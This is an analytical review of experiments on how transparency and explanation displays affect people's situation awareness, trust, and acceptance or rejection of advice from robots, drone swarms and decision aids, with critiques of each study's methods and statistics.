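The level 2 questions were true-or-false statements about what the robot could do under its current strategy, such as chop birch wood or make planks, and about the information it used, such as the amount of wood in the chest or whether the person was mining. The tree showed both, with the possible actions at the ends of its branches and the relevant information at each fork. People had to remember the answers because the screen was blank, but they did not have to work anything out.

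The level 2 gain from the status line is more puzzling, since the line showed only the robot's current action and its guess about the person's activity, without giving reasons. Yet someone who has seen "Craft Planks" knows that making planks is possible, and someone who keeps seeing "Human is Building" may suspect that the robot takes the person's activity into account. People can learn such facts without knowing how the robot combines them to reach a decision, so the gain is weak evidence that they understood why the robot acted.

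The status line did not help people answer the level 1 questions. One of these was what the robot was doing at that moment, which people could already see from the robot's view of the game. Most of the others were about quantities, such as the number of stone blocks in the chest, and neither explanation helped with those.

The level 3 questions were more demanding. One asked what the robot would do next if the person repeated their current action. To answer it from the tree, people had to combine the rules with the state of the game. Another asked how they could get the robot to chop more wood if the chest held ten pieces. These two questions test whether people can apply the rules to a new case. Others asked which conditions would make the robot mine cobblestone or craft a pickaxe, which people could answer by remembering a path through the tree.

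Each quiz drew three questions per level from the list, and the published scores combine them, so readers can't tell how much of the level 3 gain came from applying the rules rather than remembering them. The results for the tree are still the best evidence in these experiments that an explanation can help people predict a system, because at least some questions went beyond what was on the screen.

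The quiz comes close to testing one kind of justification: stating the consideration that led the robot to act. Someone who knows that the robot checks the chest before chopping wood knows part of its reason for acting. But people only had to recognise the right option, not explain an action in their own words or say whether it was a sensible way to get the house built.

### Novices sped up, experts slowed down

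In the second experiment, Paleja and colleagues had 30 people, who had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, build the house themselves. They built it first alone and then three times with the robot, once under each condition. The researchers told them they were working with three different robots, although the programming was the same each time. Half the participants could see explanations of both the robot's action and its guess about them, and the other half could see only the explanation of its action.

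The researchers measured performance by how long people took to finish the house. Solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished sooner with the status line than with the tree or no explanation. The tree gave them no significant advantage over no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without them.

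Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a robot designed to be cooperative, so paying attention to the explanation took them more time than it saved. Consistent with this, experts who saw only the explanation of the robot's action were faster than those who also saw its guess about them. For novices, the amount of information made no significant difference.

The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers formed the two groups after the data came in, and there are many ways to divide 30 people. They did divide people by solo building times, measured before anyone worked with the robot, rather than by how people responded to explanations. But the slowing of experts only just reached significance (t(33) = 2.09, p ≈ 0.04), and the comparison of more and less information split 17 experts between two groups. Another team should repeat the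 experiment with the groups defined in advance before designers rely on the result.

The workload ratings don't support the idea that the tree overloaded novices or distracted experts either. We might expect those people to report more mental effort, but NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly between the conditions. People may not notice the effort of glancing at a diagram, or the diagram may have hurt their performance in some other way. For example, players were free to test how the robot responded to them, and an interesting diagram could encourage them to experiment when they should have been building.

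The two experiments tested awareness and performance on different people doing different tasks, so together they don't show that the awareness gained from the tree failed to improve performance. The 48 viewers only watched, while the 30 builders had to finish a house, and some builders may hardly have looked at the tree. The researchers labelled the conditions in the second experiment by the level of awareness each display had supported in the first, but they didn't measure the builders' awareness. They had a good reason, since freezing the game to do so would have disrupted the building, but nobody knows whether the builders' awareness rose at all.

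People rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it came with a tree than when it came with no explanation, even though the robot was the same and the tree had not made either group faster. A designer who relied on users' opinions would have chosen the wrong display for both groups.

### When people rate their own awareness

Other researchers have varied explanations in similar ways but asked people to rate their own awareness. In *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2022), Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey tested 180 people in an online game about defending cities from missiles. An agent could aim on the player's behalf, but it made the wrong decision 20% of the time. Players could take over the aiming whenever they wanted.

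The researchers designed six visual displays, two for each SAT level, and gave each display to 30 people. At every level, one display was descriptive (it gave players information for their own decisions) and the other was prescriptive (it steered them towards a particular choice). Everyone also played without help as a baseline. The table shows how performance changed, in percentage points, when players had a display but aimed for themselves.

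| Display | SAT level | Type | Threatening missiles hit | Hits that were real threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes marking threats and non-threats | 1 | Prescriptive | −1 | −1 |
| Priority numbers | 1 | Descriptive | +4 | +5 |
| Squares sized by priority | 2 | Prescriptive | +7 | +1 |
| Missiles' paths | 2 | Descriptive | +3 | +5 |
| Agent's planned order of targets | 3 | Prescriptive | −9 | −1 |
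| Graph of recent performance | 3 | Descriptive | 0 | +2 |

Showing the agent's plan did the most harm, although this display most directly shows what the agent will do next. When the agent was aiming, people who could see its plan also took over for less time than people who saw the threat shapes, priority squares or missile paths. This greater reliance on the agent is not obviously good, because one in five of its decisions was wrong.

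Daronnat and colleagues conclude in their abstract that descriptive displays helped more than prescriptive ones. They write the opposite in one sentence of their discussion, but the figures support the abstract. On a score that combines both measures in the table, the descriptive displays gained 5, 4 and 1 points, while the prescriptive ones lost 4, gained 4 and lost 8.

The differences between levels are weak evidence because each combination of level and type had only one display. A bad result for the agent's plan may reflect a cluttered drawing rather than a problem with predictions. The labels are also debatable. The missile paths are classed as an explanation of why the agent chose its targets, but they show where the missiles are going, and players have to infer the agent's reasons.

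Self-rated awareness did not differ significantly between the displays, with or without the aiming agent. The researchers measured this with a three-item version of SART, whose scores usually have little relation to quiz results. The experiment provides evidence about performance and reliance, but we cannot tell from it whether any of the displays made people more aware.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, got a more favourable result with 22 students. The students worked with both an assistant that recommended unmanned vehicles for a search and a program that kept a ship on course. When the displays included reasoning, average SART scores rose from about 17 to 23, workload fell from about 42 to 36, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%.

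The vehicle task may explain why seeing the assistant's reasoning was so useful. The assistant scored vehicles on travel time, search time and fuel, then ranked them. Students sometimes received newer information that changed the ranking, and had to decide whether the recommendation still held. Everyone had the formulas, but only the fuller display showed the calculation. Students who saw it could correct one figure when they learned that a vehicle had slowed down, instead of working through the whole calculation themselves.

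The explanation in this case also saved the student some work. The fuller display for the ship also analysed abnormal readings to help with the diagnosis, which is as much extra assistance as a reason. The accuracy figures combine both tasks, so the gain cannot be attributed to understanding alone. But it does suggest that reasons are worth displaying when people can use them in their next decision, as the students could, whereas an expert Minecraft builder with a cooperative robot could safely ignore them.

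### When the robot makes a mistake

Operators most need to understand a system when it is wrong, but most of the quizzes above did not test this. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes the last experiment in the squad-member project. In this experiment, the robot sometimes misread a situation and took the wrong action. People watched it cross a training course with a group of soldiers and then evaluated it.

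The robot's display always gave its actions, the reasons for them and the expected outcomes. In some trials it also gave the underlying logic of its decisions. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding more explanation, and it cannot show what would happen if the display gave no reasons.

People who saw the robot make a mistake rated it as less reliable and trusted it less, whether or not they could see the deeper logic. Their ratings of its reliability recovered slowly if it made no more mistakes, but they remained less confident in their own judgement of it. Seeing the deeper logic raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information.

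Ideally, a person who understood the cause of a mistake would lower their trust selectively. If the robot had mistaken a fallen branch for an enemy, they would doubt it in woodland but not on an open road. General ratings of trust and reliability cannot show this. The soldiers in the simulation also always responded correctly, so people could spot the robot's mistakes without knowing its reasons, by noticing when it acted differently from the soldiers. An operator working alone with a robot would not have that clue.

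## Experiments on supervising robot swarms

A robot swarm may have no single machine whose reasons a display could show. Each robot follows simple rules and exchanges information with others, and hundreds of these exchanges together determine where the group goes. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023) surveyed 26 swarm experts about the questions an explainable swarm should answer. According to the paper, it is unclear whether explanations that help people work with other kinds of AI would also help them work with swarms.

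The Roundtree experiments tested whether people could supervise a swarm better when its state was easier to see, not whether stated reasons helped them. The experiments are unusual in measuring pop-up use, predictability and justification together.

### Four groups of drones looking for a new site

Roundtree and colleagues modelled the task on honeybees choosing a new hive. One operator supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones over a city. Each group's drones flew out from a hub to find sites within 500 m, judged how good each site was, and returned to recruit other drones. The aim was to move each hub to the best site in range, then repeat this from the new position. The operator also had to keep two groups from moving to the same site.

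A group committed to a site once 30% of its drones favoured it, and moved there at 50%. The operator could influence the choice with three commands. "Investigate" made ten undecided drones favour a site, and the operator could repeat it to add more. "Abandon" made a group ignore a site. "Decide", available once a site had 30% support, ended the search and sent the group there.

Each participant worked with two algorithms. The self-deciding algorithm could choose a site without help. It also corrected for distance. Without this correction, the drones may choose a mediocre nearby site over a better one farther away, because they return from the nearby site sooner and can recruit for it more often. With the operator-led algorithm, the drones found and assessed sites but could not build agreement, so the operator had to gather support for a site and make the final choice.

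Each person used one of two displays. The drone display showed all 800 drones on a map, with different colours for those that were undecided, favoured a site or had committed to one. More valuable sites were a brighter green. The abstract display left out the individual drones and showed each group as an icon divided into quarters, one for each stage of the decision. A quarter grew brighter as more drones reached that stage. The top half of each site's icon showed the site's value in green, and the bottom half showed in blue how much support it had from the group that supported it most.

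Both displays had pop-up windows. Right-clicking a site showed the percentage of each group that supported it, and right-clicking a hub showed how many of its drones were at each stage.

### Higher scores on the abstract display

The analysis covers 56 people, 28 on each display. With each algorithm, they did an easy part, where the best sites were close to the hubs, and a hard part, where the best sites were farther away. Each part lasted about ten minutes. The researchers asked one question a minute, starting 50 seconds in, and 12 per algorithm. The level 3 questions were about the near future, such as whether support for a certain site would fall.

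| Average result | Self-deciding, drone display | Self-deciding, abstract display | Operator-led, drone display | Operator-led, abstract display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions correct | 65.3% | 89.9% | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Level 1 | 58.6% | 91.7% | 80.0% | 94.1% |
| Level 2 | 72.3% | 88.4% | 65.2% | 91.4% |
| Level 3 | 65.5% | 89.9% | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| Decisions that chose the best site | 75.0% | 88.4% | 75.3% | 92.9% |

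The people with the abstract display scored significantly higher at every level with both algorithms, and their groups moved to the best site more often. In a companion paper that covers only the self-deciding algorithm, Roundtree and colleagues report that these people also rated their own awareness higher. But they found the work more mentally demanding. The researchers suggest that working out what a group is doing may take more effort from an icon than from watching its drones stream towards a site.

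### How much of the gap came from the display?

Participants at Oregon State used the drone display and those at Vanderbilt used the abstract one, so the displays were not assigned at random. The two groups did not differ significantly in spatial reasoning or weekly computer use, but they could have differed in other ways, such as how the local researchers trained them.

The two groups also had different amounts of practice. Participants at Oregon State used the self-deciding algorithm and then the operator-led one. Those at Vanderbilt also used a third algorithm, an older version of the self-deciding one, before the operator-led trial. Some of them used it first, so they had completed a trial before they started with the self-deciding algorithm. The extra practice could explain part of the Vanderbilt group's advantage on both the questions and the decisions.

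Roundtree and colleagues count 13 of the 24 questions that relied on information in the site pop-ups, or 16 if hub pop-ups are included. For example, one level 1 question asked which groups were investigating a particular site, and the operator needed the pop-up to answer it if several groups were in range. Reliance on pop-ups may be why people using the drone display with the self-deciding algorithm did worse on level 1 than on level 2, although level 1 is supposed to be the simplest.

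These were real-time probes, so people could look for the answer after hearing the question, and according to the log, they did. With the self-deciding algorithm, they right-clicked on sites an average of about once while responding to a question. The questions also came at regular intervals, and the researchers suspect that some operators learned to expect them and opened windows in advance. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect quick reading of the screen.

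Pop-up use does not fully explain the gap between the displays, though. With the self-deciding algorithm, people using the abstract display spent 31% of the decision time with the pop-up open for the site their group eventually chose, compared with 22% for people using the drone display. With the operator-led algorithm, the abstract display's users had it open for less of the time than the drone display's users (44% compared with 51%), yet they still answered far more questions correctly. Some of their advantage probably came from the display's clearer layout or from differences between the two groups of people.

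### Predicting what a swarm will do

Comparing the algorithms gives the clearest evidence on predictability, since everyone used both. Level 3 scores were about 13 points higher with the self-deciding algorithm on each display, but the difference was significant only on the abstract display (89.9% versus 76.8%).

Tiredness might explain this result, but practice cannot, because people used the self-deciding algorithm first and should have been better at the task by the second trial. The mix of questions also differed slightly between the two algorithms. Each person was asked only about three level 3 questions per algorithm, so a 13-point difference is less than half a question per person.

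Roundtree and colleagues suggest that the self-deciding algorithm behaved as people expected, since they knew its purpose was to find the best site. Alternatively, the same question may have been harder with the other algorithm. If a group cannot agree without help, its future support for a site depends largely on the operator's next commands, so people had to predict their own behaviour as well as the swarm's. Either way, the gain came from how the swarm worked and not from an explanation of it, since neither display gave the drones' reasons with either algorithm.

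A second measure gave the opposite result. The researchers timed how long operators took to give the "decide" command once a group had committed to a site, assuming that someone who foresees the next stage will act sooner. Operators took about 40 seconds with the self-deciding algorithm and 35 with the operator-led one. But the operator-led swarm needed the command to move, while the self-deciding swarm could finish the job without it. An operator who confidently predicted that it would do so had a good reason to wait, so a slow command may be a sign of good prediction.

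Asking people to predict movement avoids this difficulty. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, compared four displays. The first showed the position and heading of every robot. The second showed only the swarm's average position and an ellipse around it. The third showed a few "leaders" chosen from the edge of the swarm, and the fourth showed a few leaders spread through it. People predicted as accurately from the ellipse as from the display of every robot, and less accurately from the leaders.

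This suggests that designers can simplify a display, provided that the summary keeps the information the task requires. An ellipse shows where a swarm is and how far it extends, which is most of what people need to predict its movement. It would be much less useful for predicting which of two sites a group will choose. In their review of earlier work, Roundtree and colleagues found that abstract displays did as well as or better than traditional ones in some tasks, but worse when people had to steer a swarm to one place while avoiding other places.

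A display can also predict the robots' movements for the operator. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, studied people who searched for targets with a swarm over a delayed connection. The delay made the swarm harder to control, and a display of where each robot would be 20 seconds later helped to remove the effect. Operators no longer had to work out the future positions themselves, though the robots were no easier to understand.

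### Abandoning the best site

People with the abstract display answered more questions correctly, but they also made the apparent mistake of abandoning the best site more often. With the self-deciding algorithm, the best site made up 43.6% of the sites they abandoned, compared with 32.4% for people with the drone display, though the difference was not significant. With the operator-led algorithm, the figures fell to 21.0% and 18.6%.

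*Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations*, a 2024 follow-up by Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams, makes clear that the first figure is a share of abandoned sites, so it does not mean that people abandoned the best site in almost half of their decisions. With the self-deciding algorithm, people gave the "abandon" command only about once in ten decisions. Many operators' percentages must therefore be based on one or two commands, and individual results ranged from 0 to 100%. The rarity of the command also explains how people could reach the best site in 88% of decisions despite such a high rate of abandoning it.

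Even so, 43.6% is surprisingly high. A group usually had about four sites to choose from, so an operator who abandoned sites at random would abandon the best one about a quarter of the time. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that the half-sized green patch on the abstract display made a site's value hard to see, or that supervising four groups overloaded the operators.

Some of these commands may have been correct. Operators had instructions to keep two groups from moving to the same site, so if group I was already heading for the best site, the operator had good reason to make group II abandon it. The measure, as the researchers describe it, does not account for this. The researchers could have distinguished such commands from mistakes by asking operators why they gave them.

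### What open windows reveal about reasons

Roundtree and colleagues predicted that operators with the self-deciding algorithm and the abstract display would be able to justify their actions accurately. Justification here means having grounds for one's own commands. The results did not support the prediction. However, the experiment did not directly measure whether operators had such grounds, so it gives little reason to think they lacked them.

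The researchers inferred justification from behaviour. Left-clicking a group showed the sites in range and marked the abandoned ones, and right-clicking a site opened or closed its pop-up. The researchers counted both kinds of click, and recorded whether people abandoned the best site and whether a site's pop-up was open when they abandoned it. With the self-deciding algorithm, the pop-up was open for 33.8% of abandoned sites on the abstract display and 23.9% on the drone display, but the difference was not significant.

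An open pop-up is weak evidence that an operator had a good reason to abandon a site. The pop-up showed how much support the site had, but the usual reason to abandon a site was its low value, which was visible on the icon. An operator who saw a pale green site was justified in rejecting it without opening the pop-up. Another might have opened the pop-up several minutes earlier to answer a quiz question and never closed it. Judged by the log, the second operator would seem to have more justification than the first.

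Clicks also had no consistent relationship with quiz scores. On the drone display with the self-deciding algorithm, people who right-clicked more on sites in the 15 seconds before a level 2 question were more likely to answer it correctly (r = 0.37). On the abstract display with the operator-led algorithm, people who made more of these clicks did slightly worse on level 1 questions (r = −0.24). In the companion paper, Roundtree and colleagues report the same positive correlation of 0.37 but mistakenly describe it in their discussion as a benefit of fewer clicks. The mistake is understandable because a correlation in either direction would be easy to explain.

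The main paper also treats clicks that accompanied correct answers as a sign that people's interactions were "accurate and justified". But even if an operator correctly identified which group supports site 7, we don't know why she then sent more drones there. She may have wanted to push support past 30% or confused site 7 with another site.

One problem with the pop-ups shows why the missing reasons matter. When a hub moved, a few drones sometimes got lost and never received the message to abandon a site. The pop-up then showed some support for a site that the group was already ignoring. Roundtree and colleagues think this led some people to repeat the command to try to bring support down to zero, although one command was enough. If so, those operators were responding reasonably to a misleading number, and training them to pay more attention to the screen would have made things worse. The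 log records only a repeated command, which could equally have come from an operator who had forgotten giving the first one.

### A display that previews each command

Bhagat Smith and colleagues tried to fix these problems by moving the most useful information from the pop-ups to the icons. On their new displays, a progress bar on each hub shows which site has the most support and how close the group is to choosing it. A large red cross covers every site that a group has abandoned.

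The displays also preview the effect of a command before the operator gives it. The Simple version uses a tick for a good effect, a dash for a neutral one and a prohibition sign for a bad one. The Informed version shows how the command would change support for the leading site and the chance of choosing the best site. Twenty-five people used both versions with a self-deciding swarm, and the researchers compared the results with those from the earlier abstract display.

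| Average result | Earlier abstract display | Simple | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions correct | 89.9% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| Decisions that chose the best site | 88.4% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Best site as a share of abandoned sites | 43.6% | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| "Abandon" commands per decision | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Right-clicks on sites | 82.4 | 12.5 | 11.2 |

The redesigned displays did much worse than the earlier ones on quiz scores and much better on abandoned sites, but neither comparison is fair. The new questions were harder. For example, the researchers replaced a yes-or-no question about whether a group was likely to select a site with one asking which of the four groups could select the best site faster by investigating a certain site. Someone guessing would get the first question right half the time and the second a quarter of the time. The decisions were also harder, because each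 group always had at least four sites to choose from, while in the earlier experiment sites disappeared as groups moved to them. Encouragingly, people still chose the best site about as often as before.

The fall in the share of abandon commands that hit the best site is also less impressive than it looks, because people gave the command about ten times as often. Multiplying the averages suggests that, per 100 decisions, people abandoned the best site roughly 4 times on the earlier display, 7 on the Simple one and 17 on the Informed one. These estimates could be some way off, but they are no evidence that the mistake became rarer. The share fell because people abandoned many more poor sites, which is how the command is meant to be used.

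Bhagat Smith and colleagues conclude that people better understood how their actions affected the swarm. That may be right, but the preview could produce the same behaviour without any understanding. An operator can avoid a command marked with a prohibition sign without knowing what is wrong with it. If asked to justify her choice, she might only be able to say that the alternative had a prohibition sign next to it. The rate of abandoned best sites was also lower with the Simple display, which gave less detail about the predicted effects.

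The redesign gives another reason to distrust clicks as a measure of justification. Right-clicks on sites fell by about 85%, most likely because people no longer needed to open a window to find the information.

### When a drone explains itself and is wrong

Some displays for groups of drones do show the reasons for the drones' actions. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, designed one for search and rescue with four drones, each making its own decisions. When a drone changed its behaviour, a short message next to it on the map showed the event and the drone's response. For example, a drone that detected mist would fly lower and slower. A more detailed explanation added a box with further information, including video frames of what the drone had detected.

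The researchers made five videos of simulated missions, each about 90 seconds long. Each of 78 crowd workers watched one video, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. After a drone explained its behaviour, the researchers paused the video and asked participants to describe what was happening in their own words. This tests comprehension better than a multiple-choice quiz, but participants had to describe the mission, not justify an action.

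In two of the videos, one drone reported mist that wasn't there while another found a person. With the short explanations, 64% of the crowd workers understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% with the detailed ones. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detailed explanations made people less aware of the situation when several things happened at once.

The conclusion is plausible, since many people complained that things were happening too fast, but the evidence is weak. With five videos and 78 people, about 16 people saw each video, so the difference is only two or three people. The paper also reports that only 25% of those with detailed explanations noticed that a drone had switched from searching to tracking, which is hard to reconcile with 48% understanding both drones' responses. The extra detail also did not seem to raise workload, as the median ratings were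 86 with the short explanations and 84.5 with the detailed ones.

In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Most of the crowd workers (87.5%) knew what the drone was doing, but on average they answered only 23% of the questions about the true state of the mission correctly. In a video where a drone responded correctly to real mist, the average was 62.5%. Five of the seven experts also believed that the mistaken drone had found a person.

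The explanation in the first video was faithful, since the drone did start tracking because it had detected a person. But nobody was there, so tracking was a mistake, like the detour around a storm that had already cleared. Unlike in the storm case, people had a video feed they could have used to check.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang write that explanations made people more inclined to accept a drone's mistakes. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no videos without explanations for comparison. People may have accepted the mistake because they trusted the drone, or because they couldn't see the object clearly. Ten of the 15 comments about difficulty recognising things in the video feeds came from people who watched the drone track the false person.

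People seem to have checked the video less thoroughly when more was happening. When only one drone reported an event, more than 80% of the crowd workers looked at its video feed or said they wanted to. When two drones reported events at once, most looked at one feed, and only about 20% looked at both. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang therefore recommend that when a drone's detection is uncertain, its explanation should direct the operator to the video to confirm or reject the detection. They expect this to lead to better decisions than showing a confidence score, but to take more mental effort. They did not compare the two approaches, and their participants watched recordings, so nobody had to decide whether to take control of a drone.

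## Experiments that score how operators accept or reject advice

Another way to test understanding is to give operators a decision aid that sometimes recommends the wrong action, and record whether they accept or reject each recommendation. Operators who understand the aid should accept its good advice and reject its bad advice.

This test partly solves the problem of people reading answers off the screen. When the aid is wrong, its explanation usually supports the wrong answer too, so an operator who repeats the display will make the wrong choice. But counting good decisions isn't enough to measure understanding. If an aid is right 80% of the time, an operator who accepts all its recommendations without understanding them will also be right 80% of the time.

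### Separating discrimination from agreement

Researchers therefore use two measures from signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise. Let H be the share of correct advice that an operator accepts, and F the share of wrong advice that she accepts. The share of wrong advice that she rejects, 1 − F, is her correct rejection rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

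The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells good advice from bad. It is zero if she accepts the same share of both. Bias, c, measures how readily she accepts advice, whether good or bad. A negative value means she leans towards accepting it.

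In a hypothetical case, a designer adds the AI's reasons for its advice to a display. Operators then accept 95% of the correct advice, up from 90%, and 50% of the wrong advice, up from 40%.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 | −0.51 |
| After | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.64 − 0 = 1.64 | −0.82 |

With explanations, operators accept more of an aid's advice but become little better at telling correct advice from wrong. Whether their decisions improve depends on how often the aid is right. If it is right 80% of the time, the share of good decisions rises from 84% to 86%, because operators gain more from the extra correct advice they accept than they lose from the extra wrong advice. If it is right only half the time, the share falls from 75% to 72.5%. The gains and losses cancel out when the aid is right two thirds of the time. A display that improves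 decisions in a laboratory with a reliable aid could therefore worsen them with a less reliable one.

### Choosing a vehicle for a mission

Much of this research uses simulated missions with uninhabited vehicles, such as drones, ground robots and boats. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people give orders to a mixed team of vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each person completed eight missions with each of three displays, which revealed progressively more about the agent. When the display revealed more, people performed better and trusted the agent more, and they didn't take longer or report more workload.

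In three of the eight missions, outside information, such as intelligence reports or what the commander wanted, made the agent's recommendation wrong. To catch the mistake, people had to realise that the agent's plan didn't fit this information. That is a demanding test of understanding, but each person's correct rejection rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only three wrong recommendations per display.

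In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar base-defense task to study how the agent's transparency affected people's performance, response time, workload and trust. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, list this experiment and Mercado's among those in which fuller displays led to better use of advice without adding time or workload. In an earlier paper, *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017) warned that showing uncertainty might make a system less usable and less trusted.

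Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments with a simpler task, which lets them give each person far more missions. A map shows two vehicles and the area they could search. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use, and how easily others could discover it. Lower scores are better, and percentages show how much each score matters for the mission. Symbols on the map mark conditions such as rain or traffic, which change a vehicle's scores only if they lie on its path. An aid called the Recommender suggests one vehicle, and the participant accepts the advice or chooses the other.

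Suppose travel time counts for 80% of the decision and the vehicles are otherwise equal. Vehicle 1 would take 10 minutes and vehicle 2 would take 12, but rain on vehicle 1's path adds five minutes, so vehicle 2 is the better choice. The Recommender does not account for the rain and recommends vehicle 1.

The basic display shows how much weight the aid gave to each score. The calculation display also has a bar for each vehicle's scores, with a symbol above the bar for every condition the aid took into account. In this example, vehicle 1's bar would show 10 with no rain symbol above it. An operator who compares the bar with the map can find the mistake without doing the whole sum.

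This explanation is faithful because it shows the calculation behind the advice, including the error. But it can make bad advice look well supported to someone who doesn't check the calculation. The bar for vehicle 1 is shorter than the other and has a green border, which marks the vehicle that the aid rated better.

### More good advice accepted, but no more bad advice rejected

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave 131 students 100 missions with each display. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw a label showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation.

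| Average result | Basic display, no label | Calculation display, no label | Basic display, label | Calculation display, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 | −0.27 | −0.39 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

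The calculation display raised sensitivity, and people worked faster and reported less workload. In 100 missions, the average student without labels accepted about 68 of the 75 correct recommendations, up from 64, but the number of wrong recommendations rejected stayed at about 18 out of 25.

The reasons made the students better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, not just more willing to accept it. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 85% to 91%, while correct rejections stayed at about 72%. If the students had only become more willing to accept advice, correct rejections would have fallen to about 61%, based on the averages in the table. However, the students improved only by rejecting less correct advice, which would disappoint designers who add explanations to help operators catch an aid's mistakes.

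The earlier results are mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which people accepted more correct advice and rejected more wrong advice when they saw more of the agent's reasoning. By contrast, Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which a fuller display lowered both sensitivity and correct rejections.

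How often people expect the aid to be wrong may explain some of the variation. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* tested 193 people on the vehicle task with a more reliable or a less reliable aid. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, a fuller display helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid, but not from the more reliable one. A plausible reason is that people who rarely see a mistake stop looking for one. If so, explanations are least likely to help operators catch errors in the most reliable systems.

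### Whether people check

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) directly measured whether participants checked the aid's advice. Participants could verify it with a calculator, but using the calculator cost them money. A bad choice cost more on some missions than on others.

When more was at stake, people used the calculator more and rejected more of the wrong advice, though they reported a higher workload. With a fuller display, they used the calculator less and no longer spent extra time on high-risk decisions, but their decisions were no more accurate.

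The researchers count the reduced checking as a benefit, which is reasonable here because people saved money and time without making worse decisions. But an operator who stops checking because she has seen the reasons relies on the display to reveal any mistake. If the aid has bad data, such as an old storm report shown without a date, its reasons will look sound, and the calculator might have been her only chance to discover the problem.

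### Letting operators choose how much to see

People might pay more attention to reasons they request than to reasons they haven't asked for. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments with an aid that was right 80% of the time. The researchers assigned the display for some missions, and for others people could choose between the basic display and the calculation display.

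Students chose the calculation display for 39% of missions in the first experiment (73 students) and 43% in the second (88 students). Individuals differed widely. In the second experiment, 21 students never chose it and 12 always did. The researchers had deliberately designed the display to add no delay or serious clutter, but many students apparently didn't think the information was worth reading.

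In the first experiment, students rated each mission's difficulty before choosing a display. They rated the missions for which they wanted the calculation 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.9 for the others. The amount of money at stake made no significant difference to their choices, which is surprising given how much it affected checking in Loft's experiment.

Having the choice did not improve people's use of the advice. In the first experiment, they accepted 91% of the correct advice when they could choose, about the same as when they always had the calculation (92%) and more than when they had only the basic display (88%). Correct rejections and sensitivity did not differ significantly. People reported a higher workload when they could choose.

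This doesn't show that people chose badly. They asked for the calculation on missions that seemed hard, where they were more likely to make mistakes anyway, so comparing their results with and without it would be misleading. The experiments were also a poor test of whether choice adds to the benefit of explanations, because the calculation display did not significantly improve sensitivity in either of them. Tatasciore and colleagues did find an improvement in sensitivity when they combined these results with four earlier experiments on the same task, but again no increase in correct rejections.

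Practice seems to matter. In the second experiment, the calculation display made no difference to sensitivity among students who used it first. Students who used it in the last of three blocks had higher sensitivity than those who used the basic display in that block. This comparison involves only about 30 people per group, but it makes sense that people need time to learn how to read a graph of someone else's calculation. Short experiments may underestimate how much an explanation display could help someone who uses it every day.

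### Information without a recommendation

In all these experiments, the reasons came with a recommendation, so it is hard to know which of the two changed people's decisions. People given the same information but no advice to agree with might think harder. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the reasons from the recommendation in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, using the vehicle task and 142 students.

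The researchers divided the students into three groups. One group had only the map and the percentages. Another also saw the system's final score for each vehicle on travel time, discoverability and fuel. The last group saw those scores and how the system had calculated them. Every student did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without one. In the missions without one, the scores were just useful calculations that might contain mistakes, since there was no recommendation for them to explain.

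The recommendation was right on 82.5% of missions. On the rest, the system had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect badly enough to recommend the wrong vehicle. It also made smaller errors that didn't change which vehicle was better, so students couldn't do well by rejecting the advice whenever they saw a mistake. In total, about a third of missions had at least one faulty figure. After choosing a vehicle, students who had the extra information had three seconds to say whether it was accurate. They then found out whether they were right.

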